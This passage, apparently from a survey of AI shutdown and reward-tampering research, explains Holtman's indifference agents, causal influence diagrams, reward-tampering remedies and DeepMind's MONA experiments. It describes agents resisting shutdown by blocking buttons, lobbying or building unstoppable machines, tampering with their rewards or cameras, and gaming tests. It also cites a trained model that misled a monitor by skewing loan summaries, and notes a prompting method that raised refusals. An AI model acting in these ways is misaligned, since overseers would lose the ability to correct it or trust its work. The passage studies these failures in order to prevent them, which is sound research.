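3. Before the press, every future in which the press happens is therefore worth V_N. The agent's whole calculation is the same as that of an agent that has only the normal reward.

Steps 1 and 2 establish the first of the 2015 conditions, that the agent shuts down when told to, and step 3 establishes the fifth, that it otherwise pursues its normal goal. These results are exact, but they need three assumptions. The agent must always be able to keep its reward function intact, and neither the rewards nor the physics of its world can depend on which reward function it has.

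Holtman put the reward function inside the simulated world to study the first assumption. One of his examples is an Unstoppable Weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, which no design can survive. Another is a Bribal Cat, which offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its own correction. The agent refuses 4 cars and accepts 6. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it accepts only offers of more than 5,000 cars. But such a penalty would also make a real agent spend heavily on protection against meteorites and pay small ransoms to anyone who threatened its code.

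After dropping the assumption about physics, Holtman found a new failure, which he called virtual self-sabotage. The agent builds a detector that reads the reward function in its own core and wrecks electric production if it finds the pure post-press reward function there. The real agent's function contains all the parts, so the detector goes off only in the calculation of V_S. In the endless factory, this lowers V_S from 100 to 0 and raises the payment from 100 to 200, so the agent collects 300 after a press instead of 200. It therefore lobbies to bring the press forward. His second design computes both values for an agent that physically holds the full reward function, so the detector never finds the pure post-press function.

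The proof alone does not guarantee that the agent will neither prevent nor cause the button press. Because the agent is indifferent to the press, it will tamper with the button for any gain, however small. In the simulation, the agent does not take an action that presses or disables the button if the action lowers a step's production by 1%. It may or may not take the action if production is unchanged, and it does take it if production rises by 1%. Carey had already warned in 2017 that a simple form of indifference need not stop a robot from avoiding its button.

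Holtman addresses this through engineering. For instance, the agent could run on the normal reward only while a remote centre keeps sending signed permission messages, so that stopping the messages counts as pressing the button. To disable that button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or attack the centre, and either would take a lot of resources. This is a reasonable safeguard, but its strength depends on the agent's abilities, and the proof was supposed to hold however capable the agent is.

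### A sixth condition

An agent that plans as if its shutdown button will never be pressed also lets its shutdown equipment decay. In one run, the factory's electric car line will break at step 10 unless the agent prevents this at step 3 by giving up one car. The agent doesn't, so after the button is pressed it builds electric cars for only three steps before the line breaks and it stands idle. Holtman therefore added a condition to the five conditions from 2015, requiring the agent to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for a minimally successful shutdown.

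To meet it, he changed the normal reward so that the agent loses 10,000 in any step that begins in a state where V_S is below a threshold he set at 5. The agent now spends resources on the repair. The penalty also counts in V_N when the agent calculates its compensating reward, so it is the same whether the press comes early or late and gives the agent no reason to lobby.

The penalty also affects which sub-agents the agent builds. In another run, the agent can build a second petrol line whose controller either stops when the main agent signals it or never stops. Both versions cost the same, so the agent has no preference without the penalty. With it, the agent builds the line that can stop, because an unstoppable petrol line earns −20 in every step after the press. Multiplying the payment by 0.9 has the same effect because the agent then still cares slightly about what happens after the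 press, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke had suggested, but that agent also lobbies a little.

Neither remedy applies to a controller that makes only petrol engines. The post-press reward counts finished cars, so the agent loses no reward if the engine line cannot be stopped. For this case, Holtman relied on an expectation that capable agents will prefer sub-agents they can redirect, because their own plans may change. He suggested reinforcing this preference, for example by making stoppable components the cheapest on the market. He concluded that his agent meets all six conditions, but his argument for the fourth rested partly on this expected preference.

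### Planning in an altered world

Holtman later presented the design again in two papers with lighter mathematics. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) replaces the single button press with a channel through which people can change the reward function repeatedly. People can then specify the stopping behaviour when they need it, so they have to define less of a safe shutdown in advance. The paper also describes an agent that provably meets all six conditions but still lobbies people for other reasons.

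*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) removes the payment. The agent plans in a model of the world that its designers have altered so that the agent's current reward function stays in force forever, whatever people do. It takes the first step of the best plan, checks which reward function is now in force, and plans again. Before the press, the factory agent plans for a world in which petrol cars always earn 2. Lobbying has no benefit there and reduces its reward by 2, so it builds cars. After the press, it plans for a world in which petrol cars always earn −2.

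Holtman regards this agent as equivalent to one with the right compensating rewards, and this construction is much easier to check. He has also argued that most model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of the world and plans with it, already approximates this design because the agent normally plans with its current reward function.

### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 a reader on LessWrong worked through the 2019 paper and concluded that it doesn't solve the problem. The reader argued that its compensating term is essentially the 2015 one and should fail in the same way. The reader also argued that Holtman had added a penalty without updating the compensating term to include it, which breaks the balance and would give the agent a reason to press its own button.

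Holtman replied that any such reason would show up as lobbying in his simulation and would have made the proof fail. He is right, because the payment uses the normal reward with the penalty already in it, so the total after a press is still exactly V_N. The first objection is stronger. Holtman's payment avoids the arm, and he now says that Soares and colleagues failed because they used a conditional probability instead of one of Pearl's counterfactuals. In 2019 he had partly blamed their choice to place the reward function outside the world. But that leaves the other 2015 failure, the disobedient machinery.

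johnswentworth pressed this point in January 2024, after a commenter told him that Holtman had solved the problem in 2019. Before the press, he argued, the agent acts as if it will keep its normal reward forever, so it has no reason to build successors that stop. The commenter answered that in the simulation the agent doesn't build unstoppable ones, and offered to code any counterexample. johnswentworth proposed one. At the start the agent chooses between two machines and can do nothing afterwards. One makes a petrol car in every step forever. The other makes petrol cars until the press and electric cars from then on.

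Holtman's formulas are enough to work this out. Take a discount factor of 0.9, no end date and no penalty yet:

| After the press | V_N | V_S | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that ignores the button | 20 | −20 | 40 | 20 |
| Machine that obeys it | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When the button is pressed after step 6, the disobedient machine is worth 20 from the start and the obedient one about 14.7. So the agent strictly prefers the machine that ignores the button, as johnswentworth predicted. This happens through the same mechanism as in 2015, in which the compensation grows to cover whatever damage the agent has arranged.

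The simulation gave a different result because its stoppable line depends on a signal from the main agent. In the imagined world where the agent keeps its normal reward, the agent never sends that signal, so both lines are worth the same. johnswentworth's machine responds directly to the button, which is also pressed in the imagined world.

With a penalty of 10,000 a step, the agent chooses the obedient machine instead. Both machines incur the penalty at first because both are making petrol cars, but the obedient machine stops incurring it shortly before the button press and the other never does. johnswentworth had expected the agent to fail even with the penalty, though with less confidence, but it passes this test. It would fail again if the machines made engines.

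He also suspected an error in Holtman's separate proof that the agent protects the post-press part of its own reward function, but that proof appears sound. If the agent corrupted this part and so earned only 60 after the press instead of 100, the payment would still be 200 − 100, because the agent calculates it with the uncorrupted version. The agent's total would therefore be 160 instead of 200. The proof covers changes to the agent's own reward function but not the machines it builds.

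Carey and Everitt, reviewing indifference methods in 2023, also judged that they fall short of the 2015 conditions. An indifferent agent need not preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown, or ensure that it receives the instruction people meant to send. Holtman's sixth condition addresses the equipment, but his agent relies on tampering requiring a lot of resources to protect the instruction.

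## Reading incentives from causal diagrams, 2019–2021

Whether a compensating reward works can depend on a single number. Designers seldom know such numbers in advance but often know which parts of a system affect which others. Everitt and other researchers at DeepMind asked how much one can infer about an agent's incentives from that knowledge alone. They used causal influence diagrams (CIDs), which show a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows.

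Decision analysts had drawn influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people make better choices. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues required the arrows to represent cause and effect, and used the diagrams to work out what an agent would want to know and to influence.

### Nodes, arrows and blocked paths

A causal influence diagram (CID) has three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes, a utility node is a number the agent tries to maximize, and a chance node is any other variable. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable at the start of the arrow affects that node. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that when the agent decides, it knows the variable at the start of the arrow. The arrows never form a loop.

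In the 2019 paper's running example, a program recommends how many calories someone should eat, and its utility is the person's fitness. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the program cannot observe. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that the tracker calculates from the step count alone.

To find out whether an observation is useful, one checks whether information can travel from it to the utility along some path, in either direction along the arrows. What the agent already knows can block a path. This depends on how the path runs through each node in the middle:

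- *Chain.* A burglar sets off an alarm, and the alarm makes the security company call. The call is evidence of a burglar, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows that the alarm went off. Knowing the middle node blocks the path.
- *Fork.* Physical activity raises both the step count and fitness. The step count is evidence about fitness only until one knows the activity itself. Here too, knowing the middle node blocks the path.
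- *Collider.* A burglar and a small earthquake can each set off the alarm. They have nothing to do with each other, so this path starts out blocked. Once the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Knowing the middle node, or anything it causes, opens the path.

Two variables are d-separated if the known variables block every path between them, in which case neither gives any further information about the other. The step count is connected to fitness through the fork at physical activity, so it is useful. The distance estimate is connected to fitness only through the step count, which the program already observes, so an optimal program can ignore the estimate. Deleting the information links from all useless observations gives the reduced diagram.

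### Why the structural version is needed

A causal diagram also shows what happens when someone sets a variable from outside, which Pearl writes as do(). Suppose a lawn's sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy in 90% of cases when the sprinkler is on and 10% when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can then be 90% confident that the sprinkler is on. If a gardener lays healthy turf, the probability that the sprinkler is on stays at 50%, because an intervention affects only variables downstream of it.

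Some questions need more detail than that. Carey's 2024 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with the same lawn, though the numbers here are slightly changed. Suppose that in one town 90% of lawns thrive only when watered and 10% only when dry. In a neighbouring town, 80% thrive only when watered, 10% always thrive and 10% never do. In both towns, an experimenter who switched sprinklers on and off at random would find 90% of lawns healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off. But the towns differ in how many of the lawns that are healthy with the sprinkler on would also have been healthy with it off. In the first town none would have been, and in the second, one in nine would.

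Some questions about incentives are counterfactual, such as whether an agent would have carried on in an otherwise identical situation if nobody had told it to stop. In a structural causal influence model, each variable other than a decision is a fixed function of its parents in the diagram and its own random input. The agent's policy supplies the function for its decision. One can then answer such questions by holding all the random inputs fixed, changing one thing and recalculating the rest.

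### From what an agent would like to what it can do

The 2019 paper defined two incentives. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if seeing it before deciding would raise the agent's maximum expected utility, and an intervention incentive if being able to set it would. Decision analysts call these positive value of information and positive value of control. For example, a player who gets 1 for correctly guessing a fair coin toss, and 0 otherwise, expects 0.5. Seeing the coin first or being allowed to place it heads up would raise this to 1, so information and control are each worth 0.5.

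A program can benefit from observing something without benefiting from controlling it, and vice versa. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the calorie program could benefit from observing them, but dirtying someone's clothes would not make them fitter. If the program already has the tracker's exact firmware as an input, the designer's identity adds no useful information, but a more skilled designer would still have improved the program's results.

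That last case shows the weakness of the definition, because the program has an intervention incentive on the designer's skill even though its advice cannot change that skill. Everitt and colleagues recognized this in 2019 and compared such an incentive to wishing that gravity were weaker. They thought these incentives could still be a useful warning, because agents sometimes have more influence than their designers assume. For example, players of *Super Mario* have found sequences of moves that make the game run arbitrary code. But a list of everything an agent would benefit from controlling is a poor guide to what it will do. In 2020 Carey, Everitt and others turned to the effects of the decision the agent actually has. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combined the two lines of work, returned to the older names for the 2019 concepts and added two new concepts.

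| Concept | Meaning for a variable X | When a diagram allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Seeing X before deciding would raise the best expected utility | X is not downstream of the decision and, given the decision and the other observations, an open path joins X to a utility node downstream of the decision |
| Value of control | Setting X would raise the best expected utility | Arrows lead from X to a utility node in the reduced diagram |
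| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision | Arrows lead from X to the decision in the reduced diagram |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's influence on X affects its utility | Arrows lead from the decision through X to a utility node |

The instrumental control incentive needs the structural model. Let *d* be some alternative decision and **pa** what the agent observes. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π*,

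$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}\,]$$

The right side is the agent's expected utility. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under *d*, while everything else still follows from the agent's actual decision. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one of which affects the world only through X. If that copy affects the utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

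Each test in the table is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the diagram fails the test, the incentive is absent whatever numbers are filled in. Completeness means that if the diagram passes, at least one set of numbers produces the incentive, so no stricter test based on the diagram alone would be sound. For the instrumental control incentive, completeness can be proved with a path from the decision through X to a utility node, where each variable copies the one before it and all variables off the path are set to 0. The agent then gets 1 by choosing 1 and 0 by choosing 0, and the whole difference passes through X.

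### The shutdown button on a diagram

Everitt and colleagues mention the shutdown button in a single sentence of the 2021 paper, as a case where designers may want a response incentive. Their definitions cover more of the problem than that. Take the figures from the 2015 model, in which an agent gets 10 for running normally and 0 for being shut down, a person wants to stop it half the time, and it can block the button by giving up 1. The agent now makes two decisions, first whether to block the button and then whether to stop. If it carries on after a press, it gets −10. The arrows are:

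- from the person's wish and from the blocking decision to the button;
- from the button and from the blocking decision to the stopping decision, as information links;
- from the button and from both decisions to the utility.

The tests handle one decision at a time, so the agent's other decision, whether to stop, has to follow a fixed rule. Suppose the agent stops if and only if the person presses the button. It then blocks the button, as in 2015, because blocking is worth 9 and leaving the button alone is worth 5. If the button instead behaved as if the agent had left it alone, but the agent still gave up 1 to block it, the utility would fall to 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Because this differs from 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the button. The diagram has the matching path from the blocking decision through the button to the utility.

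The person's wish is different because no arrow leads to it from the agent's decisions, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive there. Control over her wish would still be worth 1 to the agent, since it could leave the button alone and get 10 if she never wanted to stop it. Knowing her wish in advance is worth 0.5, because the agent would then block the button only when necessary. A diagram of a real agent that can talk to her would need an arrow from its decisions to her wish.

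Utility indifference adds a payment of 10 after a press, whatever the agent does next. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 and blocking it is worth 9. If the agent leaves the button alone and it behaves as if blocked, the utility is still 10, so the instrumental control incentive is gone. The diagram is unchanged and still passes the test, because the payment removes the incentive by making two quantities equal, and the test does not use quantities. With a payment of 9, leaving the button alone is worth 9.5, while a button that was never pressed would give 10. The incentive is back, but the agent does not act on it because blocking is worth only 9.

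The effect of Taylor's proposal, causal indifference, is visible in the causal diagram. Its agent plans as if the button were set from outside, which removes the arrow from the blocking decision to the button. Without that path, no choice of numbers in the diagram can give the agent an incentive to block the button. Holtman's later agents, which plan in an altered world model, remove the influence in a similar way.

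With the blocking decision fixed at leaving the button alone, the agent only has to decide whether to stop. Stopping is worth 0 whether or not the button is pressed, while carrying on is worth −10 after a press and 10 without one. Every optimal policy therefore does what the button indicates, so there is a response incentive on the button and, through it, on the person's wish. Adding a reward of 10 for either choice after a press doesn't change this. The 2015 paper's condition that the agent obeys a press requires a response incentive, and its conditions that the agent neither prevents nor causes a press require that there is no control incentive.

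In this model, the response incentive disappears if the agent has already blocked the button. A press then never happens, so a policy that ignores the button does as well as one that would obey it.

The incentive to respond to a shutdown button also depends on the arrow from the button to the utility. Without that arrow, the button has no open path to the utility at the stopping decision, and an optimal agent can ignore the button. The Berkeley robots that learn a person's preferences from her orders have another reason to respond, because her preferences affect both her orders and the robot's utility, which connects the two through a fork. If the robot is already certain of her preferences, it in effect knows the middle node, and the path closes. In the diagram, this is why the off-switch robot stops deferring once it is sure.

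An agent with a response incentive may still respond incorrectly. If a programmer swapped the two sets of payoffs, the agent would still have a response incentive, but it would stop when nobody had pressed the button and carry on when somebody had.

### Which arrow to remove

The main examples in the 2021 paper concern fairness and manipulation. In one, a university wants a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. The reduced diagram drops the link from gender, so the program has no incentive to respond to it. The link from the school remains, so the program has a response incentive on race. Everitt and colleagues proved that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually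 unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race would change the prediction.

One suggested fix is to withhold the school from the program. This removes the response incentive on race but gives race value of information, which it lacked when the school was an input. If another input correlated with race, the program would use it.

The other example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. It might choose posts that provoke strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. The researchers proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. This removes the arrow from the user's changed opinions to the reward, but the system still has a reason to choose posts the user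 would like. The predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts, so designers could train the model on posts shown one at a time. Later work on path-specific objectives generalised this remedy.

Designers can remove the arrow from the opinions to the reward without losing anything they wanted, but removing the arrow from the shutdown button to the utility takes away the agent's reason to obey. Indifference methods therefore have to make the button matter to the agent when it decides whether to stop, without giving it an incentive to influence the button beforehand.

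The 2019 paper analyses a system that randomly removes one of two arrows from the causal diagram. Suppose a question-answering program is rewarded when its answer proves correct, and someone asks it about a company's future. People act on its answers, so a respected program that predicts bankruptcy might cause it. Armstrong had proposed tossing a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the program gets 0 whatever happens, so the state of the world doesn't affect its reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, so it can't affect the world, and the program later gets 1 or −1 depending on whether the answer was right. The program therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so.

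### What the drawing leaves out

The tests apply to optimal policies. An agent that never discovers it can block the button will not block it, and a trained agent may have habits that no arrow in the diagram explains. The tests also show only whether an incentive exists, so they cannot distinguish an agent that would give up a tenth of its utility to control the button from one that would give up a millionth.

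An agent can change a variable even when it has no control incentive on it. Suppose the agent gains 0.1 by blocking the button because it can reuse the parts. With the payment of 10, it blocks the button and gets 10.1. Its utility would be 10.1 with or without a press, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the button. Carey added impact incentives to cover side effects like this. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable away from its value under some baseline policy. A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision. This condition covers every variable that could have a control incentive and some others.

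The test is sound only if the diagram has the right arrows. If a designer forgets that the agent can talk to the person at the shutdown button, the test will wrongly exclude an incentive to persuade her. Everitt and colleagues argued in 2021 that this is less of a problem than in other uses of causal models, since many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. They also noted that causal diagrams do not easily represent relationships that change over time.

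Researchers can build and analyse these diagrams with PyCID, an open-source Python library that James Fox and colleagues published in 2021. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models use PyCID to diagram their task before acting and revise the diagram as they went. On a benchmark of harmful code, an agent built on GPT-4o refused 47% of the tasks with this method, compared with 31% when the prompt only stressed safety and 18% with a plain prompt. Agents became somewhat worse at everyday phone tasks, partly because they asked for consent before reading messages. The software checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts but not whether the arrows are correct, so these results come from prompting a model to think about consequences, not from the theorems.

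### Several decisions, several agents

The shutdown example needed two decisions, but the 2021 tests allow only one. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways around this. The first is to hold all the other decisions to fixed rules, as above, but real agents adjust their later decisions to their earlier ones. The second is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision, but this works only when there is a single agent, and incentives can no longer be tied to particular steps.

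Value of information was the first of the four concepts to be properly extended to diagrams with several decisions. In 2022 Chris van Merwijk and colleagues proved a complete test for a single agent that forgets nothing that would still be useful. The agent in the shutdown example meets this condition because it remembers whether it blocked the button. The condition fails when two decisions affect the same utility and neither is made with knowledge of the other. Carey's thesis proved that observations can matter in a class of diagrams that fail the condition, but a complete test was still missing.

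Even the basic concepts work differently when there are several agents. More information never hurts a lone decision-maker, but it can hurt a poker player whose opponents know about it and play more cautiously. Similarly, a person at a shutdown button who learns that the agent blocks buttons may cut the power instead. The example does not allow for this because it uses a fixed probability of one half.

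It can also be unclear what to draw as the agent. Carey considers a Q-learning program that acts over two steps, which can be drawn in two ways without changing the program or its effects on its surroundings. If the diagram treats the program as choosing an action to maximise its reward, the next state lies between the action and the reward, and the program can have an instrumental control incentive on it. If the agent is instead the part of the program that picks whichever action has the highest learned value, the next state is only a side effect, with no control incentive.

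*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A researcher can look for such systems by changing the environment and observing what adapts, instead of deciding in advance which node is a decision. The paper's condition for using the single-decision tests in a larger system is that no other part of the system adapts to the change being studied. The tests therefore suit a button wired to a simple sensor better than one controlled by an attentive person.

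## Designs that remove the incentive to tamper, from 2019

Causal influence diagrams can represent a whole scheme for training an agent as well as a single decision. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses them to compare the assumptions of the main proposals for safe AI. Two of these proposals have the agent learn what a person wants. In reward modelling, the agent trains a model of the reward on human feedback and then maximises the model's output. The diagram has a path from the agent's behaviour through the feedback to the reward, so the agent may gain by influencing the feedback. In the Berkeley group's cooperative game, the reward comes directly from the person's hidden preferences, so the agent cannot change what counts as a good outcome by influencing the person's actions.

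In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman drew a causal influence diagram of one of his own indifferent agents and found a limit of the method. The same diagram fitted the agent equally well without its safety layer, because compensating rewards leave the arrows unchanged. Such diagrams are more informative about designs that remove an arrow.

### Two kinds of reward tampering

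Everitt and Hutter worked out several such designs with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, published in a journal in 2021. The designer wants the agent to do a particular task, but the agent's reward comes from a physical process consisting of a program that computes the reward, sensors that supply its input, and often a channel through which people update the program. An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with this process.

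In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or the updates to that program. For example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. Blocking a correction also counts, so this kind of tampering overlaps with the shutdown problem. In input tampering, the program stays the same but receives false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

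The paper illustrates the first kind with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but by mistake the program gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent crosses the square where the user stands, the user corrects the program. Two other squares hold the program's settings, and the agent flips a setting's sign by stepping on its square.

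The remedy is to judge future plans by the present reward function. Write $S_t$ for the state of the world at step t and $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force then. At step k, a standard agent maximises the first sum below, and the redesigned agent maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent can no longer make a bad future score well by rewriting the program. But it plans again at every step, and the program may change between steps, so the designer has to decide whether the agent should take such changes into account. An agent that does, like the realistic agent of 2016, will try to prevent them. One that ignores them, like the ignorant agent of 2016, will not.

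Suppose the grid holds one rock and one diamond, and the reward counts once, at the end:

| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Changes the settings so that both objects score +1, then delivers both | 2 | 0 |
| Present function, foresees change | Avoids the user and delivers the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Present function, ignores change | Crosses the user's square, then delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

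The last agent sets out to fetch the rock. It expects a reward of 1 whether or not it meets the user, so it takes the direct route. After the correction, it plans for the diamond.

The paper leaves the choice between the two designs to the designer. An agent that foresees changes to its reward function also protects it from accidental ones, while an agent that ignores changes doesn't protect it at all. The second design suits shutdown better, but the agent won't prepare for a correction it could have predicted.

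The diagrams also made the assumptions explicit. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world, not itself. The first assumption fails if other agents can read the reward function, because an agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent that foresees change, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

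Using the current reward function to evaluate outcomes can also go wrong when that function represents a person's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob first rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them he rates it at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they arrive shows him the theories, accepting −100 at first to get +100 at every later step. A system that always uses his initial preferences does nothing if he didn't believe the theories when it learned those preferences. If he already did, it keeps him believing them, which they call reward lock-in. They compared eight objectives and found that each one either rewards undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal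 choice.

For input tampering, the paper suggests computing the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of from its sensors. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. A program that counts diamonds in the image rewards this, but one that uses the agent's estimate of where the diamonds are does not, because the agent knows the pictures are fake. Such an agent would also gain nothing by putting a piece of paper in front of its camera, as the agent in the 2022 reward-provision argument does. However, the program must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could gain by entering belief states that the program misreads.

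### Rigging the lessons

Some agents learn their reward function from people while already acting on it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues compared such an agent to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is easier, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother.

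Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever goal it ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet asking the father would have given it more reward under either goal it might adopt, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues defined two conditions that a good learning process should meet. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with:

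$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h] \ \text{ is the same for every policy } \pi$$

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and the condition must also hold from any point partway through. The child's process fails this condition because one policy is certain to lead to the banker's reward function and another to the doctor's. They proved that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in the way the child does. For every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to such a sacrifice.

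An agent can still have a reason to tamper with an unriggable process. For example, a chess program plays white or black according to a coin toss and gets 1 for winning. Before the toss, it can switch its goal so that it gets 1 for losing instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier. The stronger condition, uninfluenceable, requires that facts about the world fix the reward function and that the agent can only discover those facts. If the child's parents always agree, asking either of them reveals which answer is right. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds in expectation if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

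In one of their simulations, a Q-learning agent moves on a grid where it can visit a parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Both parents would say "doctor", but until the agent asks, its reward is an even mixture of the two possible reward functions. The agent goes straight to the money and never asks, earning 4.9 under the mixture but −0.1 under the correct function. An agent that foresees a shutdown order could avoid its overseers for the same reason.

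Their remedy is to define the agent's goal by a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write the goal itself. That incentive disappears if the agent is told to maximise the goal that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. In the simulation, the counterfactual agent used the answer it would have got by going straight to the mother, so it fetched the stethoscope at once and earned a reward of 0.9.

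This remedy works poorly for shutdown. Armstrong and colleagues noted that if people can modify a learning process while the agent runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable, and a shutdown order is such a modification. A counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction, as the concert robot ignored the real wristband. The reward-tampering paper proposes combining the two approaches. The agent would learn by an uninfluenceable process but ignore the possibility that people will change that process, so they could still replace the process if it goes wrong.

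### Effects that bypass a protected variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalised several of these designs. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's political opinions are an example. They train the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the user's opinions, instead of rewarding the right opinions.

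Let *a* be the agent's action, *ā* a harmless default action, and Z the delicate variable. The path-specific objective is the expected utility when the agent takes *a* but Z develops as it would have after *ā*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\ Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

In practice, the designer follows four steps:

1. Draw the causal diagram and mark the delicate variables.
2. Estimate how those variables would develop without the agent's influence. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how they normally change, or simply hold them at their present values.
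3. Simulate the agent's actions with the delicate variables set to these estimates.
4. Train the agent on the simulated reward.

The diagram of this training problem has no arrows from the agent's actions to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. A standard agent does so and collects 10. With the person's position as the delicate variable, the short path is always blocked in the simulation, so the agent takes the long one. The agent can still respond to events it did not plan. When the researchers made 10% of its moves random, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

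The accidental push shows the method's main weakness, which is that removing the incentive does not prevent side effects. The variable must also be stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even recommending topics at random caused some drift. The objective is also difficult to estimate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot measure it, so the designer needs a good simulator or further assumptions.

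Planning with the current reward function is the special case in which the reward program is the delicate variable and the designer holds it fixed. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt showed that Taylor's causal indifference is another case, where the blocked path runs from the agent's first action to the shutdown instruction. The accident problem also applies to causal indifference, because the agent may still take the button apart for materials.

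### MONA, a test in trained models

Three years later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried a related idea on language models. Their training method, *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), scores each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. An ordinary agent also learns from what happens afterwards, so it can discover a trick that takes several steps. A MONA agent makes long plans only to the extent that the overseer approves of each step in advance.

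A proof using the 2021 diagram criterion shows that an ordinary agent can have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can have one only on the immediate result of its action and on the reward and approval for that action. The MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about the current step.

They then compared the two kinds of training in three settings, giving both the same feedback in the first two:

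- *Writing tests, then code.* A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The feedback on the tests covered correctness but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times and a program that passed it without solving the problem. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but better on hidden ones.
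- *Loan decisions.* The model summarised an application and then decided from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The correct answers matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Without using nationality, the best possible score was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached about that score. Ordinary training exceeded it by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor did not notice.
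- *Blocking a camera.* On a small grid, an agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it sees the first box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in both boxes. MONA taught it to push in one.

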